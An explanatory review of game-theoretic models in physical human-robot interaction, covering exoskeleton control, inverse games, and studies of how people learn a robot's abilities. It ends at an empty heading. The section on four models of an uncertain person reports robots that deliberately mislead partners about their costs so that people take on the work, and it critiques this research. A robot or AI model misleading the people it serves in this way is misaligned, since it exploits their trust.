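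A wrist exoskeleton is a motorised brace that moves the same joint as the wearer's muscles. In rehabilitation, the wearer and the device may both be following a known movement, and the wearer should keep pushing even when the movement is going well. A robot that treated every upward push as a correction would keep raising the path when the wearer was only supporting her share of the load.

A one-step illustration shows what else can go wrong. A person pushes with force h and a robot with force r, and together they should reach 1. Each minimises

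½(1 − h − r)² + ½(own push)²

Each side's best push equals the error left after both have pushed, so at equilibrium h = r = 1/3 and the remaining error is also 1/3.

Suppose the robot sees the push of 1/3 and assumes that the person acted alone. The best solo push for someone who puts weight q on accuracy is q/(1 + q), so the robot infers that q is 1/2, although the person's true weight is 1. It also predicts that she will still push 1/3 when the help is removed, but she would actually push 1/2.

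The size of this bias depends on how much the robot helps. In the next table, the person's true weight is always 1, and only the robot's cost of effort changes.

| Robot's weight on its own effort | Robot's push | Person's push | Accuracy weight inferred if the robot ignores its own push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

A robot that ignored its own push would think that she cared less about accuracy whenever it helped more.

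The bias is easy to correct here. The person's push is q times the remaining error, so a robot that includes its own push in the calculation gets q = 1 in every row. Losey and colleagues' model of the person also includes the robot's action. The bias therefore comes from leaving out the robot's influence, and a robot can learn objectives without this bias. But in a longer movement, a record of the robot's past forces may not be enough. The person might leave an error alone because she expects the robot to fix it, and explaining that requires a model of what she expects.

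### Estimating how a person responds to errors

In a differential game, the players act continuously and their actions change a shared state, such as the position of a handle. *Differential game theory for versatile physical human–robot interaction* (Li, Carboni and colleagues, 2019) uses one to control a robot whose handle a person moves to a target. Drnach and Ting explain the method in *Ask this robot for a helping hand*. The robot estimates the person's control law, which is how the force she applies depends on the handle's speed and distance from the target. It predicts the handle's motion from that estimate and its own force, and corrects the estimate when the handle moves differently. It then computes its best strategy given the updated estimate.

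Suppose the handle is 10 centimetres from the target and the robot predicts that the person will apply 0.2 newtons per centimetre of distance, or 2 newtons. If the handle moves as though she had applied 3 newtons, the robot raises its estimate towards 0.3 newtons per centimetre and can apply less force itself.

In tests with healthy people, the robot gave more help when the user was too weak to finish the reach. As the user improved, it shifted from assisting to challenging them. It also coped with a simulated user who slowly regained strength and with one whose control was highly variable.

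Musić and Hirche, in *Haptic Shared Control for Human-Robot Collaboration*, extended the method to moving targets. They objected that earlier studies of reaching didn't support the cost function that Li and colleagues had assumed for people, which left it unclear whether people follow the equilibrium strategy. They also cited experiments by Inga and colleagues (2018) in which people's cost functions changed when they shared control with a machine. If so, a robot can't assume that a cost function learned from recordings of someone moving alone will still apply when they share control.

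The results also depend on how the robot uses its estimate. In *Guiding Co-Adaptation in Physically interacting Human-Robot Teams* (Flipse, 2021), 18 people shared a steering wheel with two versions of a game-theoretic controller. The first did less as the person did more, and the second matched the person's effort. Both improved tracking compared with manual control, the first more than the second. But people also took a smaller share of the control with the first version, both by the robot's estimate and by their own impression. The second version may therefore be better for someone who is meant to be exercising.

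Some game-based controllers make little use of their model of the human. *SoftNash* (2025) defines a cost function for the human, but its robot takes the human's current command as given and responds to it.

### The model predictive game controller

Li and colleagues' controller assumes that people plan over an infinite horizon. Hafs, Farr and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* that this assumption can prevent the robot from identifying a person's costs. The robot learns about the person from how they respond to errors, so it can't identify their costs when the pair does the task without errors. The infinite-horizon theory also requires effort to fall to zero once the movement settles, which doesn't happen when someone is holding up a load.

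Their own controller plans 1.5 seconds ahead. They tested it on a wrist exoskeleton carrying a 1-kilogram load. The wearer bent their wrist up and down to follow a moving target on a screen, which also showed the next 1.5 seconds of the target's path.

Write e for the error in the wrist's angle, v for the error in its speed, and u_h and u_r for the torques (turning forces) of the human and the robot. The model assumes that the person minimises

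½ ∫ (θ₁e² + θ₂v² + u_h²) dt

over the next 1.5 seconds, while the robot minimises

½ ∫ (30e² + 0.1v² + (1.5 − λ)u_r² + (0.5 + λ)u_h²) dt

The robot has to estimate θ₁ and θ₂, which measure how much the person cares about errors in angle and speed. Engineers choose λ, the assistance parameter, between 0 and 1. At 0, the robot weights its own effort three times as heavily as the person's. At 0.5 it weights them equally, and at 1 it weights the person's effort three times as heavily as its own.

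In the one-step game, the robot and the person push at the same moment, so the robot can't influence her torque, and adding her effort to its cost function would not change its push. Over time, though, the robot can save her effort by reducing the error before she responds to it. Suppose the error starts at 1, the robot pushes first, and the person then pushes half of what remains. A robot that minimises the squared final error plus its own squared effort pushes 0.2, and she pushes 0.4. If the robot also counts her squared effort, with the same weight as its own, they each push 1/3.

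The controller extends this reasoning to the whole 1.5 seconds by working backwards:

1. At the end of the horizon, no future costs remain, so both sides' future costs are zero.
2. One small step earlier, the controller works out how each side's total future cost depends on the current error, assuming that both will follow their best rules from then on.
3. These costs determine each side's best rule for that step. Each rule has a part that corrects errors and a part that deals with known demands, such as gravity and the turns in the path.
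4. The controller repeats this until it reaches the present. It has to do the calculation for both sides together, because each side's future cost depends on how the other will react.

The robot's equation has an extra term for the effort that an error will require from the person. A higher λ makes that term larger, so the robot corrects errors more strongly. The resulting rules form a Nash equilibrium. The robot applies only the first torque in its plan, then solves the game again 10 milliseconds later.

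### Fitting the person's costs during the movement

The exoskeleton estimates the wearer's torque from the measured motion, the known properties of the device and standard tables of body measurements. To find the weights θ₁ and θ₂, it solves an inverse game over the last quarter of a second. It solves the game at each step of that period using candidate weights, compares the torque this predicts for the wearer with the estimated torque, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference.

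This takes a lot of computation, so the algorithm evaluates at most six candidates before it passes on its best estimate, and the next update starts from that estimate. Stopping early also reduces the risk of fitting noise.

Hafs and colleagues fix the person's weight on effort at 1, since doubling all three weights would leave the behaviour unchanged. Inverse games have other ambiguities. In the one-step game, a person who also wanted to spare the robot effort would still push 1/3, so the robot could never detect this from her push. *Infinite-Horizon Inverse Linear-Quadratic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise* (2026) shows how to find every set of cost parameters that fits an observed equilibrium. *Identifying Time-varying Costs in Finite-horizon Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2025) bounds the error in the costs when the robot has to estimate the equilibrium from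 a limited number of recordings.

Any cost functions that reproduce the person's behaviour are adequate while the task stays the same. The choice between them matters when the robot reuses them under different conditions. In *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games*, Ren and Kamgarpour (2026) studied what happens when the system's dynamics change, as they would with a heavier load. They proved that the resulting change in cost is bounded in proportion to the change in the dynamics and the error in the identified cost functions. Their traffic simulation and experiments with real robots were consistent with this bound. Slightly wrong cost functions should therefore be safe to reuse on a slightly different device, but the result doesn't cover people whose own cost functions change when the device does.

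### Thirty people with the exoskeleton

Hafs and colleagues ran three experiments with young, right-handed adults who had no known movement impairments.

| Experiment | Participants | What it compared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Actively following the target and relaxing, both with λ = 0.5 |
| 2 | 20 | The game controller with λ = 0.5 and no assistance |
| 3 | The same 20 | The game controller with λ = 0, 0.5, 0.7 and 1 |

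The first experiment checked whether the estimates made sense. θ₁ rose and levelled off within about 15 seconds when people were active, and quickly dropped to near zero when they relaxed. The estimates of θ₂ were too small to distinguish the two conditions, so the rest of the analysis relied on θ₁.

In the second experiment, people used significantly less torque and muscle activity with the controller than without assistance, and their errors in angle and speed were smaller. Their tracking was as good in the first assisted trial as in the last, but the correlation between the human's and the robot's torques rose over the trials, which suggests people were still learning to work with the device. The estimates of θ₁ were fairly stable for each person. Differences between people accounted for 74% of the variance, and differences between trials by the same person accounted for the other 26%.

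In the third experiment, each increase in λ led people to do less and the robot to do more. The error in angle didn't change significantly and the error in speed fell slightly, so λ mostly changed who did the work. People still contributed even when λ was 1. Those with the highest θ₁ at one value of λ tended to have the highest at the others, except at 1, because the robot did so much of the work there. The two torques were most closely correlated when λ was 0.5 and 0.7.

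The experiments did not compare the game controller with an objective-learning controller or with simple assistance, such as impedance control around the known path. Almost any motor that carries part of the load would reduce the wearer's effort. The experiments therefore show that the game controller works and that λ adjusts it predictably, but not that these benefits require a game-theoretic controller.

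Franceschi, Beschi and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling and analysis of pHRI with Differential Game Theory*, came closer to the missing comparison. In simulation, they compared a controller that ignores the partner's strategy, one that plays a Nash equilibrium, and one that minimises a weighted sum of both sides' costs. The simulated person's target for the robot arm was 1 metre and the robot's was 0.5 metres. With the first two controllers, both sides kept pushing against each other after the arm had stopped. With the third, they settled on a compromise target and could both stop pushing. The third controller gave the person the lowest cost only when her costs had more than about 60% of the weight. Their preliminary tests with a real person involved one trained operator.

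### Why the estimated costs changed with assistance

The estimate of θ₁ fell as λ rose, although the difference between λ = 0 and λ = 0.5 wasn't significant. The robot's estimate in the one-step game would have fallen in the same way if it had left out the robot's own push. But Hafs and colleagues' controller includes the robot's torque and is given λ, so if people had fixed costs and played the equilibrium, the estimate should have stayed the same.

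People may really have cared less about accuracy when the robot was doing more, which would agree with the experiments that Musić and Hirche cite. Alternatively, the model may have been wrong about how people respond, and this error may have distorted the estimate of θ₁. The model's predictions of people's torque were off by about 0.3 newton metres on average, mostly because they were too low. That is a large error for a device whose motor was limited to 2 newton metres. Hafs and colleagues suspect that the model fails to account for noise in people's senses and movements. *Inverse Linear-Quadratic Gaussian Differential Games* (2025) develops a method that estimates the noise together with the costs.

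Under either explanation, θ₁ is a useful measure of how involved someone is at the current setting, and Hafs and colleagues suggest using it to tailor rehabilitation. It is less reliable for predicting what the same person would do at another setting. A therapist who used the estimate at λ = 1 to predict unassisted movement would probably expect too little effort, as the robot in the one-step game did. The method is also untested on real movements that involve several joints and on patients, whose muscles may resist movement in ways the model leaves out.

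### Whether people move as the game predicts

The evidence that the controller works is stronger than the evidence that people control their movements in a game-like way, although Hafs and colleagues call the latter compelling. People did adjust to the robot, but someone who pushed in proportion to the error she saw would also push less when the robot pushed more, even if she had no idea of the robot's strategy.

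Experiments with pairs of people test this more directly. Besides the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, Braun and colleagues tested a rope-pulling game in which two players moved a virtual mass, one needing to move it sideways and the other forwards. They would have wasted the least force by both pulling along the diagonal, but in the Nash equilibrium each pulls only in their own direction. Four pairs tended towards the equilibrium on average, though individual games could differ a lot from it. Four people who played both sides, one with each hand, tended towards the diagonal. The paired players couldn't see each other's hands and had to learn through repeated trials how their movements affected each other, so they didn't need to reason about the game to get close to its equilibrium.

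The Nash equilibrium only approximates how people behave, however. *Bounded rational response equilibria in human sensorimotor interactions* (Lindig-León, Schmid and Braun, 2021) compared three versions of the prisoner's dilemma with the same equilibrium, in which both players defect. The versions differed in how much extra force one player felt for departing from it. That player defected significantly more often when the extra force was large and less often when it was small, whereas exact equilibrium play would have been the same in all three versions. The other player, whose forces never changed, behaved the same throughout.

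A quantal response equilibrium predicts this pattern. In it, both sides are noisily rational, and each responds to the other's noisy behaviour. If β is 2 and defecting is better by 1 point, a player defects 88% of the time. If it is better by only half a point, the rate falls to 73%. The fit improved further when Lindig-León and colleagues allowed for people's initial habits, such as avoiding the corners of the workspace. For an exoskeleton, this suggests that a model that assumes perfectly rational wearers will be least accurate where a mistake has only minor consequences for the wearer.

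In *Involuntary feedback responses reflect a representation of partner actions*, Sullivan, Buggeln and colleagues tested whether people take account of a partner's control law at all. In two experiments with 48 participants each, pairs moved a shared cursor that stayed halfway between their hands. Each person had to get the cursor into their own target, which could be wide or narrow. Sometimes the cursor or the targets suddenly jumped sideways. People with a wide target didn't need to correct for the jump themselves, but they still helped correct for it when their partner's target was narrow.

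Sullivan and colleagues compared the movements with four models. In one, each person acts as if alone, which is also what the biased robot in the one-step game assumed. The movements best matched a model in which people account for their partner's control law and care about their partner's costs half as much as their own. The effect even appeared in the force people applied 180 to 230 milliseconds after a jump, too early for a voluntary reaction.

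These results support giving an exoskeleton a strategic model of its wearer, but they suggest that the model may assume too much selfishness. Hafs and colleagues left concern for the robot's effort out of the model because they saw no reason for people to have it. That seems reasonable when the partner is a motor, and Sullivan's participants worked with other people, so the experiments don't settle whether wearers care about a robot's effort.

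### When the robot has the wrong target

The main limitation of Hafs and colleagues' controller is that it needs the target trajectory in advance. In their experiments, the researchers generated the path and displayed it on a screen. A therapist could do the same for an exercise, but nobody specifies the path beforehand when a person reaches for a cup at home. Li and colleagues' robot also needs the goal, and Franceschi and colleagues gave their robot the person's target.

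Suppose that in the one-step game the person wants to reach 1.5, but the robot assumes that they both want to reach 1. Each pushes as hard as the error that remains to their own target, so she pushes 0.67, the robot pushes 0.17, and they reach 0.83. The remaining error to the robot's target is only 0.17. Because it has her target wrong, the robot concludes that she weights accuracy four times as heavily as she does. If she wanted to reach 2, they would reach exactly 1. The robot would then calculate zero remaining error, and no weight on accuracy could explain why she was still pushing.

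Losey and colleagues' robot would treat these pushes as evidence that it had the wrong objective, which would be correct here but wrong for a wearer who was only doing her share of the work. The robot could distinguish the two by varying its help. If it pushed 0.5, the person who wants to reach 1.5 would also push 0.5, while someone who wanted to reach 1 and cared four times as much about accuracy would push 0.4.

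## Clearing a table with a robot the person does not yet understand

Someone who has just met a robot may not know what it can do or what its objective is, so a model that assumes she best-responds to that objective is wrong at first. The model becomes more accurate as she learns, and what she learns depends partly on what the robot chooses to do in front of her.

### Failing on purpose

*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) studies this with a robot arm and a cluttered table. The person puts cups in a blue bin, and can also move the bins or empty the water bottles. The robot can move one or both of two bottles to a red bin, or stay idle. The team scores a point for each object in the bins at the end of a round.

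There are two things the person doesn't know. The robot has no information about where a green bin is, so when it reaches for the nearer bottle it may push that bin and knock the blue one off the table, cups included. It also can't lift the farther bottle while it is full of water, and it stops moving if it tries. These are the team's scores:

| | Person clears cups | Also moves a bin | Also moves a bin and empties the bottle |
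|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot stays idle** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Robot picks up nearer bottle** | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **Robot picks up both bottles** | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The robot acts first, and the person responds with the action she believes is best. At the start she has no reason to move a bin or empty a bottle, so she only clears the cups. After each round, with probability α, she learns the best response to the action the robot has just taken; otherwise she learns nothing. Nikolaidis and colleagues call this partial adaptation. From watching the robot knock over a bin, she can learn to move the bin but not to empty the bottle.

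They set α to 0.9 and gave each team three rounds. Suppose the robot tries for both bottles in the first round. The person clears the cups, the robot stops at the full bottle, and the team scores 0, 2 less than if the robot had stayed idle. But there is now a 90% chance that she will move the bin and empty the bottle next time, so the expected score for the second round is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. By the third round she has had two chances to learn, so the expected score is 0.99 × 4 = 3.96. The expected total is 7.56, compared with 6.78 for picking up only the nearer bottle every time and 6 for staying idle.

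With fewer rounds, the lesson isn't worthwhile. Over two rounds, trying for both bottles is worth 3.6 and staying idle is worth 4. Over three rounds, the lesson is worthwhile only if α is above about 0.63. Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017) note in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* that people vary a great deal in how they adapt, so a single α for everyone is a simplification.

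A robot that can tell whether the person has learned does slightly better. If she missed the lesson in the first round, it can stay idle for the other two, which raises the expected total to 7.6. Nikolaidis and colleagues proved that such a robot should teach early. Once the person has learned how to respond to an action in the best plan, the robot should keep to the best action she has learned. This makes the plan quick to compute. A robot that must infer what she knows from her behaviour faces a harder problem, with 3ᵐ possible states of knowledge for m robot actions.

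### Sixty people and a table

Sixty participants from a university campus each did three rounds with one robot. The study compared partial adaptation with complete adaptation, in which a person who learns anything from one action learns the best response to every action. It also varied what the robot knew. Some robots had to infer whether the person had learned, while for others the experimenter asked the participant after each round and entered the answer.

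A robot that assumes complete adaptation starts with the nearer bottle, because this scores 1 instead of 0 and, under that assumption, teaches the person just as much. It then tries for both bottles, expecting 3.6. If the person adapts only partially, they have learned only about the bin, so the second round scores 0 and the whole task scores 1 + 0 + 3.6 = 4.6.

Teams with the partial-adaptation robot scored 42% more when the robot had to infer whether the person had learned, and 52% more when the experimenter told it. The overall effect of the adaptation model was significant (p < 0.001). With the complete-adaptation robot that had to infer learning, six of ten people didn't empty the bottle in the second round. People didn't follow the partial-adaptation model exactly either. Three of eleven emptied the bottle in the first round because they had time to, and 73% knew the best response by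 the second round, compared with the predicted 90%.

The study is good evidence against assuming that one demonstration teaches everything, but weaker evidence that the robot needed a model of learning. A much simpler robot that assumed people already knew all the payoffs would have done equally well here. It would expect a payoff of 4 from trying for both bottles, so it would try for both in every round, as the partial-adaptation robot did. In a task with one or two rounds, however, the simpler robot would try for the bottle and fail, while the partial-adaptation robot would stay idle. In simulations with randomly generated payoffs, the advantage of partial over complete adaptation also shrank in very long tasks, since people eventually learn the payoffs anyway.

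The payoff table includes no penalty for looking incompetent. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), people watched videos of a robot and bet on whether it would succeed. After a failure, their confidence largely recovered once they had seen two successes, and the table-clearing plan aims for the same sequence. But people who had seen a failure first still rated the robot's reliability at 3.88 on average, compared with 4.58 among the others. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), a study of repeated failures, reports that people expect a robot to acknowledge or correct a failure that is easy to notice. Nikolaidis and colleagues' robot displayed an error message about its torque limits, and the experimenter briefly explained torque. Without that help, fewer people might have worked out that the water was the problem.

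### Four models of an uncertain person

The table-clearing robot gains when the person learns the truth, because they share a score. If their objectives differ, the robot may gain more when she learns something false. Losey and Sadigh analysed a game in which the robot knows both objectives, while the person knows her own and has only a probability distribution over the robot's. The robot's best behaviour depends on which of four models of the person it uses:

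| Assumption about the person | Best behaviour for the robot |
|---|---|
| She already knows its objective | Play its part in the Nash equilibrium |
| She will believe any objective it chooses | Act as if she believed whichever one suits it best |
| She is rational, and allows for the robot trying to influence her | Play its part in an equilibrium that includes her beliefs |
| She is trusting, and assumes the robot acts as if she knew its objective | Choose actions partly for what she will infer from them |

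In the example, a person and a robot set a table over two turns. Each can bring up to two plates per turn, but they can't carry plates at the same time. At the end, each gets a point for every plate on the table. Each also loses points for the plates it carries. The loss for each turn is the square of the number of plates carried, multiplied by 0.2 for the robot and 0.25 for the person.

A robot that isn't trying to influence anyone brings a second plate if the extra point is worth the extra effort. With a cost of c, going from one plate to two costs c × (4 − 1), or 3c, so it brings two plates whenever c is below 1/3. These are the outcomes when the person behaves as the robot assumes and expects the robot's cost to be low:

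| Assumed person | Robot's plates | Person's plates | Robot's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the objective | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Believes anything | 0, then 0 | 2, then 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Rational | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Trusting | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

The trusting person sees the robot bring one plate and reasons that a robot that found carrying easy would have brought two. She concludes that carrying is hard for it and brings the next two herself. The robot gives up 0.4 points in the first turn by leaving the second plate behind, then gains 0.8 in the second by leaving all the work to her. Its total rises by 0.4 and hers falls by 2. Although nobody programmed the robot to deceive, it chooses the misleading action because that maximises its own score under a model in which people take its actions at face value.

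The rational person knows that the robot might bring one plate to raise her estimate of its cost. Since she also expects that cost to be low, her estimate rises only to 0.22, which isn't enough to make her carry anything, so the robot does the work. But her caution protects her only if she already has a fairly good idea of the robot's cost. If she thought every cost from 0 to 1.5 was equally likely, she would expect any robot with a cost between 1/7 and 1 to bring one plate. Her average estimate would then be 4/7, well above 1/3, and she would carry the next two plates, as the trusting person does.

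### Pulling the table the wrong way

Losey and Sadigh also simulated a person and a robot pushing a table to a goal. The robot that assumed the person was trusting began by pulling the table away from the goal. This convinced the simulated person that the robot put little weight on reaching the goal, so she took over. Both the person and the robot had lower costs than with the first two kinds of robot listed in the table above.

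That makes the tactic look more benign than it does in the plates example, but the simulated people began by assuming the robot's cost of effort was about 0.1, when it was about 5 and their own was about 1. Almost any signal that raised their estimate would have led to a more sensible division of work. When the people didn't learn from the robot's actions, pulling the table back was wasted effort, and the other robots could do better.

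Ten volunteers then used a keyboard to balance a simulated pole on a cart with a robot's help. One robot always pushed towards balance, and the other deliberately unbalanced the pole at the start. People controlled the cart for significantly more of the time with the second robot, although the pole stayed upright for less of the time. They also got its objective wrong: on a seven-point scale, their agreement that the robot's goal was to keep the pole upright was 3.45, compared with 5.60 for the first robot. Yet they felt they understood both robots about equally well.

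A falling pole needs more correction whatever people believe about the robot, so the questionnaire is better evidence than the extra effort that the robot misled them. The second robot followed a simple rule inspired by the trusting model, so the study didn't test the plan the model computes. Losey and Sadigh suggest using such behaviour in rehabilitation, where too much help can make patients passive. A therapist could get a similar effect without misleading the patient by lowering the assistance setting, as Hafs and colleagues' exoskeleton allows.

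### Should a helpful robot be transparent?

Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey (2023), in *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?*, found that it isn't always best for a robot to show a person everything it can, even when the two share an objective and the robot therefore has no reason to exploit her. In their game, the person doesn't know whether the robot is "capable" or "confused". They call a robot opaque if the person ends up with the same belief whichever type it is.

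In one example, a person and a robot move together along a line from 0 to 2, starting at 0.6. Finishing at 0 earns 1 and finishing at 2 earns 2. In each of five steps, the person can move 0.2 and the robot moves 0.1, but a confused robot can only go left. The person thinks there is a 20% chance that the robot is capable. They can just reach 2 if the robot is capable and both go right from the first step. In the solution, both types of robot go left and earn 1, so the person never finds out which type she had.

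That solution depends on her learning slowly. Someone who could identify the robot from one move should go right first. If the robot also goes right, they continue and earn 2. If it goes left, there is still time to turn back and earn 1. This plan has an expected value of 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, which beats going straight to the nearer end, but the person in the example learns too slowly for it to work. In simulations from many starting points, opacity was likewise optimal more often when people learned slowly or had little time. In very short tasks, opacity was sometimes optimal even when the person learned as fast as possible.

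The same team compared opaque robots with transparent ones, which received a bonus for revealing their type. Thirty people shared control of a simulated car online, and 13 built block towers with a real robot arm. Both groups scored significantly higher with the opaque robot, and neither clearly preferred one robot to the other. In the tower task, people identified the robot's type 75% of the time when it was transparent and 48% of the time, no better than guessing, when it was opaque.

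The scoring in the tower task favoured opacity. The team gained 0.5 points if both players chose the same block and lost 0.5 if they didn't, while each tall block added only 0.1. Two tall blocks therefore scored 0.7, two short ones scored 0.5, and a mismatch with one tall block lost 0.4. Aiming for a tall pair was better than a certain short pair only if the chance of a match was above 82%. Knowing which block the robot would pick next was therefore much more useful than knowing what it could do. The opaque robot chose the same block whichever type it was, which hid its abilities but may have made it easier to predict.

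A robot can also be open about its rule for sending signals without revealing its intention each time. Peng, Driggs-Campbell and Dong (2025), in *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy*, apply this idea to a car that may nudge forward at an intersection. Suppose drivers think the car goes first 20% of the time, and they drive carefully only if they think the chance is at least 40%. The car announces that it will nudge whenever it intends to go, and also 37.5% of the time when it intends to stop. A nudge then means a 40% chance that the car will go, so drivers who know the rule still do best to drive carefully when they see one.

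Drivers may not fully trust the signal, so in Peng and colleagues' model, a driver with trust θ moves only a fraction θ of the way from her original belief to the one the signal supports. With these numbers, a driver with a trust of 0.5 takes care only if the car nudges on no more than a sixth of its stops. If her trust is below 0.25, she won't take care whatever the car signals. Peng and colleagues call the approach transparent because drivers know the rule, but most nudges in the full-trust example are bluffs. They tested their method only in simulation, where the car already knew the driver's trust level.

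### How people revise their view of a robot

Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, had 30 people drive a simulated car through 20 merges with each of three controllers. The first signalled clearly that it would accommodate the drivers, and they gained more ground on it as the merges went on. The second was hard to predict and held its place better, but its median trust rating was 2 out of 7, compared with 5 for the first. The third switched between the two styles based on its recent success and its estimate of the driver's belief. It held its place about as well as the second and had a median trust rating of 3.

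Mun and colleagues conclude that the first controller lost influence because it was predictable, and that predictability reduces a car's influence whether it is expected to yield or to merge. As evidence, they report that a predictably assertive car did no better in simulation than one that predictably yielded. But they had programmed the simulated driver to turn aggressive whenever she stayed fairly sure what the car would do for several steps, even if she was sure it would not yield. In the merging game, a driver who is certain that the robot will merge does best to let it in. A predictably assertive car might therefore keep its influence over real drivers, but no participant encountered one.

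These models also differ in how they assume people learn. In Nikolaidis and colleagues' model, the person learns either a whole row of the payoff table or nothing, while the simulated people in the table-pushing and merging studies shift their beliefs a little at a time. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reanalyzes data on people's reported beliefs about an AI's accuracy, and separates whether feedback changes the report at all from how far the report moves. The distinction matters for a robot that plans around an average. If half the people ignore a demonstration and the other half learn everything from it, the robot would plan for a half-convinced person, which describes none of them.

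People probably learn some things about a robot faster than others. In *Leveraging Passive Compliance of Soft Robotics for Physical Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025), participants' confidence about a robot partner's strength rose from 3.84 to 4.74 out of 5 after they worked with it. Social abilities seem to take longer to judge. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026) followed blind people who used a navigation robot over several weeks. Some became more confident, while others stayed the same or lost confidence in the third week. A model in which people never forget or reconsider what they have learned would not predict those declines.

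A robot could instead learn from data how people learn. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) used recordings of people still learning, such as their first attempts at operating an unfamiliar robot arm. Their method treats each action as noisily rational given what the person believed at that moment, and fits a rule for how the belief changes with experience. In a user study, a robot arm that planned with such a rule helped people become better operators. The rule applies only to the task it came from, and it assumes that the person ignores the robot's actions when planning her own. Because the planner chooses whatever experiences earn the robot the most reward, a robot with a different reward could use the same method to leave her with a false belief.

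## Machines that adapt to a person and steer them

Most of the robots described so far needed a model of the person to influence her. Losey and Sadigh's table-setting robot, for example, had to know her objective before it could mislead her. In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) built machines that influence people without estimating what they want. *Scientific Reports* published a journal version (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2025).

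### A game with a bar on a screen

The participants, whom Chasnov and colleagues recruited online, moved a cursor left and right to make a bar on the screen as small as possible. The cursor's position h ran from −1 to 1. The height of the bar depended on h and on a number m, which a machine chose and the participant couldn't see. Each side had a cost to minimise:

person's cost = ½h² + (7/30)m² − (1/3)hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

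machine's cost = ½m² + h² − hm

For a fixed m, the person's cost is lowest at h = m/3 − 2/15. For a fixed h, the machine's cost is lowest at m = h. Both conditions hold only at h = m = −0.2, the Nash equilibrium.

In the human-led equilibrium, the person chooses h knowing that the machine will respond with m = h. Her cost then becomes 0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096, which is lowest at h = 0.2. These are the costs at the two equilibria and at three other outcomes that matter below:

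| Outcome | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Human-led equilibrium | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Mutually consistent expectations | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
| Person's optimum | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.185 |

Chasnov and colleagues ran three experiments with this game, each with 20 people and a different kind of machine.

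### A faster machine makes the person the leader

In the first experiment, the machine changed m a little at a time in whatever direction lowered its own cost. With this cost function, that means moving towards the person's position:

new m = m + α(h − m)

The machine did this 60 times a second. It closed half the gap in about four seconds with α at 0.003, and in about a tenth of a second with α at 0.1. Each person played with seven values of α between 0 and 1. People ended up close to the Nash equilibrium at the slowest setting and close to the human-led equilibrium at the fastest.

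The machine's speed matters because people learn by moving the cursor and watching the bar. Suppose someone at the Nash equilibrium moves from −0.2 to −0.1. If the machine stays where it is, her cost rises from 0.144 to 0.149, so she moves back. If the machine follows her at once, her cost falls to 0.116, so she keeps going. A fast machine therefore gives the person the leader's advantage, and in this game that does not raise the machine's own cost.

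The experiment required little strategic thinking from participants. At the slowest setting, α was zero and Chasnov and colleagues fixed m at −0.2. At the fastest setting, the machine copied the person exactly. In both cases, the person only had to find the lowest point of a curve and didn't need to know that another player existed. This makes the predictions more useful to engineers, because they don't depend on people reasoning about the machine. It also means that reaching an equilibrium is weak evidence that people do reason about it.

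Braun and colleagues found that pairs of people playing pushing and pulling games tended towards Nash equilibria. The players in each pair probably adapted at similar speeds. A machine can adapt much faster or slower than its human partner, so results from pairs of people may not predict where a person and a machine will settle.

What people can see also affects how they act. *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with actions in two dimensions. One group of 30 saw only their current cost, shown as the size of a circle. Another 30 saw a grid of shaded dots showing the cost of nearby positions. A faster machine again moved people towards the human-led equilibrium, but the grid moved them back towards the Nash equilibrium. The likely reason is that the software calculated the shading with the machine's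 action held fixed, so the grid didn't show how the machine would respond if they moved.

### A machine that estimates the person's reactions

In the second experiment, the machine followed a rule, m = Lh, and changed the slope L between trials. It began with a slope of 1, which is the same as copying the person, and then repeated these steps ten times:

1. It played one 20-second trial with its current rule and another with a small constant added to m.
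2. It divided the change in the person's typical position by the change in its own. This gave r, an estimate of how far she moves when m rises by 1.
3. It adopted the slope that would minimise its own cost if she kept reacting that way, L = (1 − 2r)/(1 − r).

Someone who responds perfectly to a slope of 1 has an r of −0.2, so the next slope is 1.4/1.2, or about 1.17. She then reacts differently to the new slope, and the machine updates again. In theory, the process settles at a slope of 1.35 and an r of −0.54. Game theorists call this a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium, which means that each side correctly predicts how the other reacts and uses the best rule given that prediction.

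People and machines moved most of the way to the predicted equilibrium. By the last round, neither side's slope differed significantly from the prediction, though their average positions were still between the human-led equilibrium and the predicted one.

In theory, this change lowers the person's cost from 0.080 to 0.060 and more than doubles the machine's, from 0.020 to 0.043. The machine does best when h is zero, and its estimate implied that raising m would push the person back towards zero, so it chose a steeper slope. But with a steeper slope, each move to the right pulls m further towards the 0.7 that she would like, so she moved further right. Each update was the best reply to her previous reactions, but it didn't account for how the update itself would change them.

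### A machine that tests its own rules

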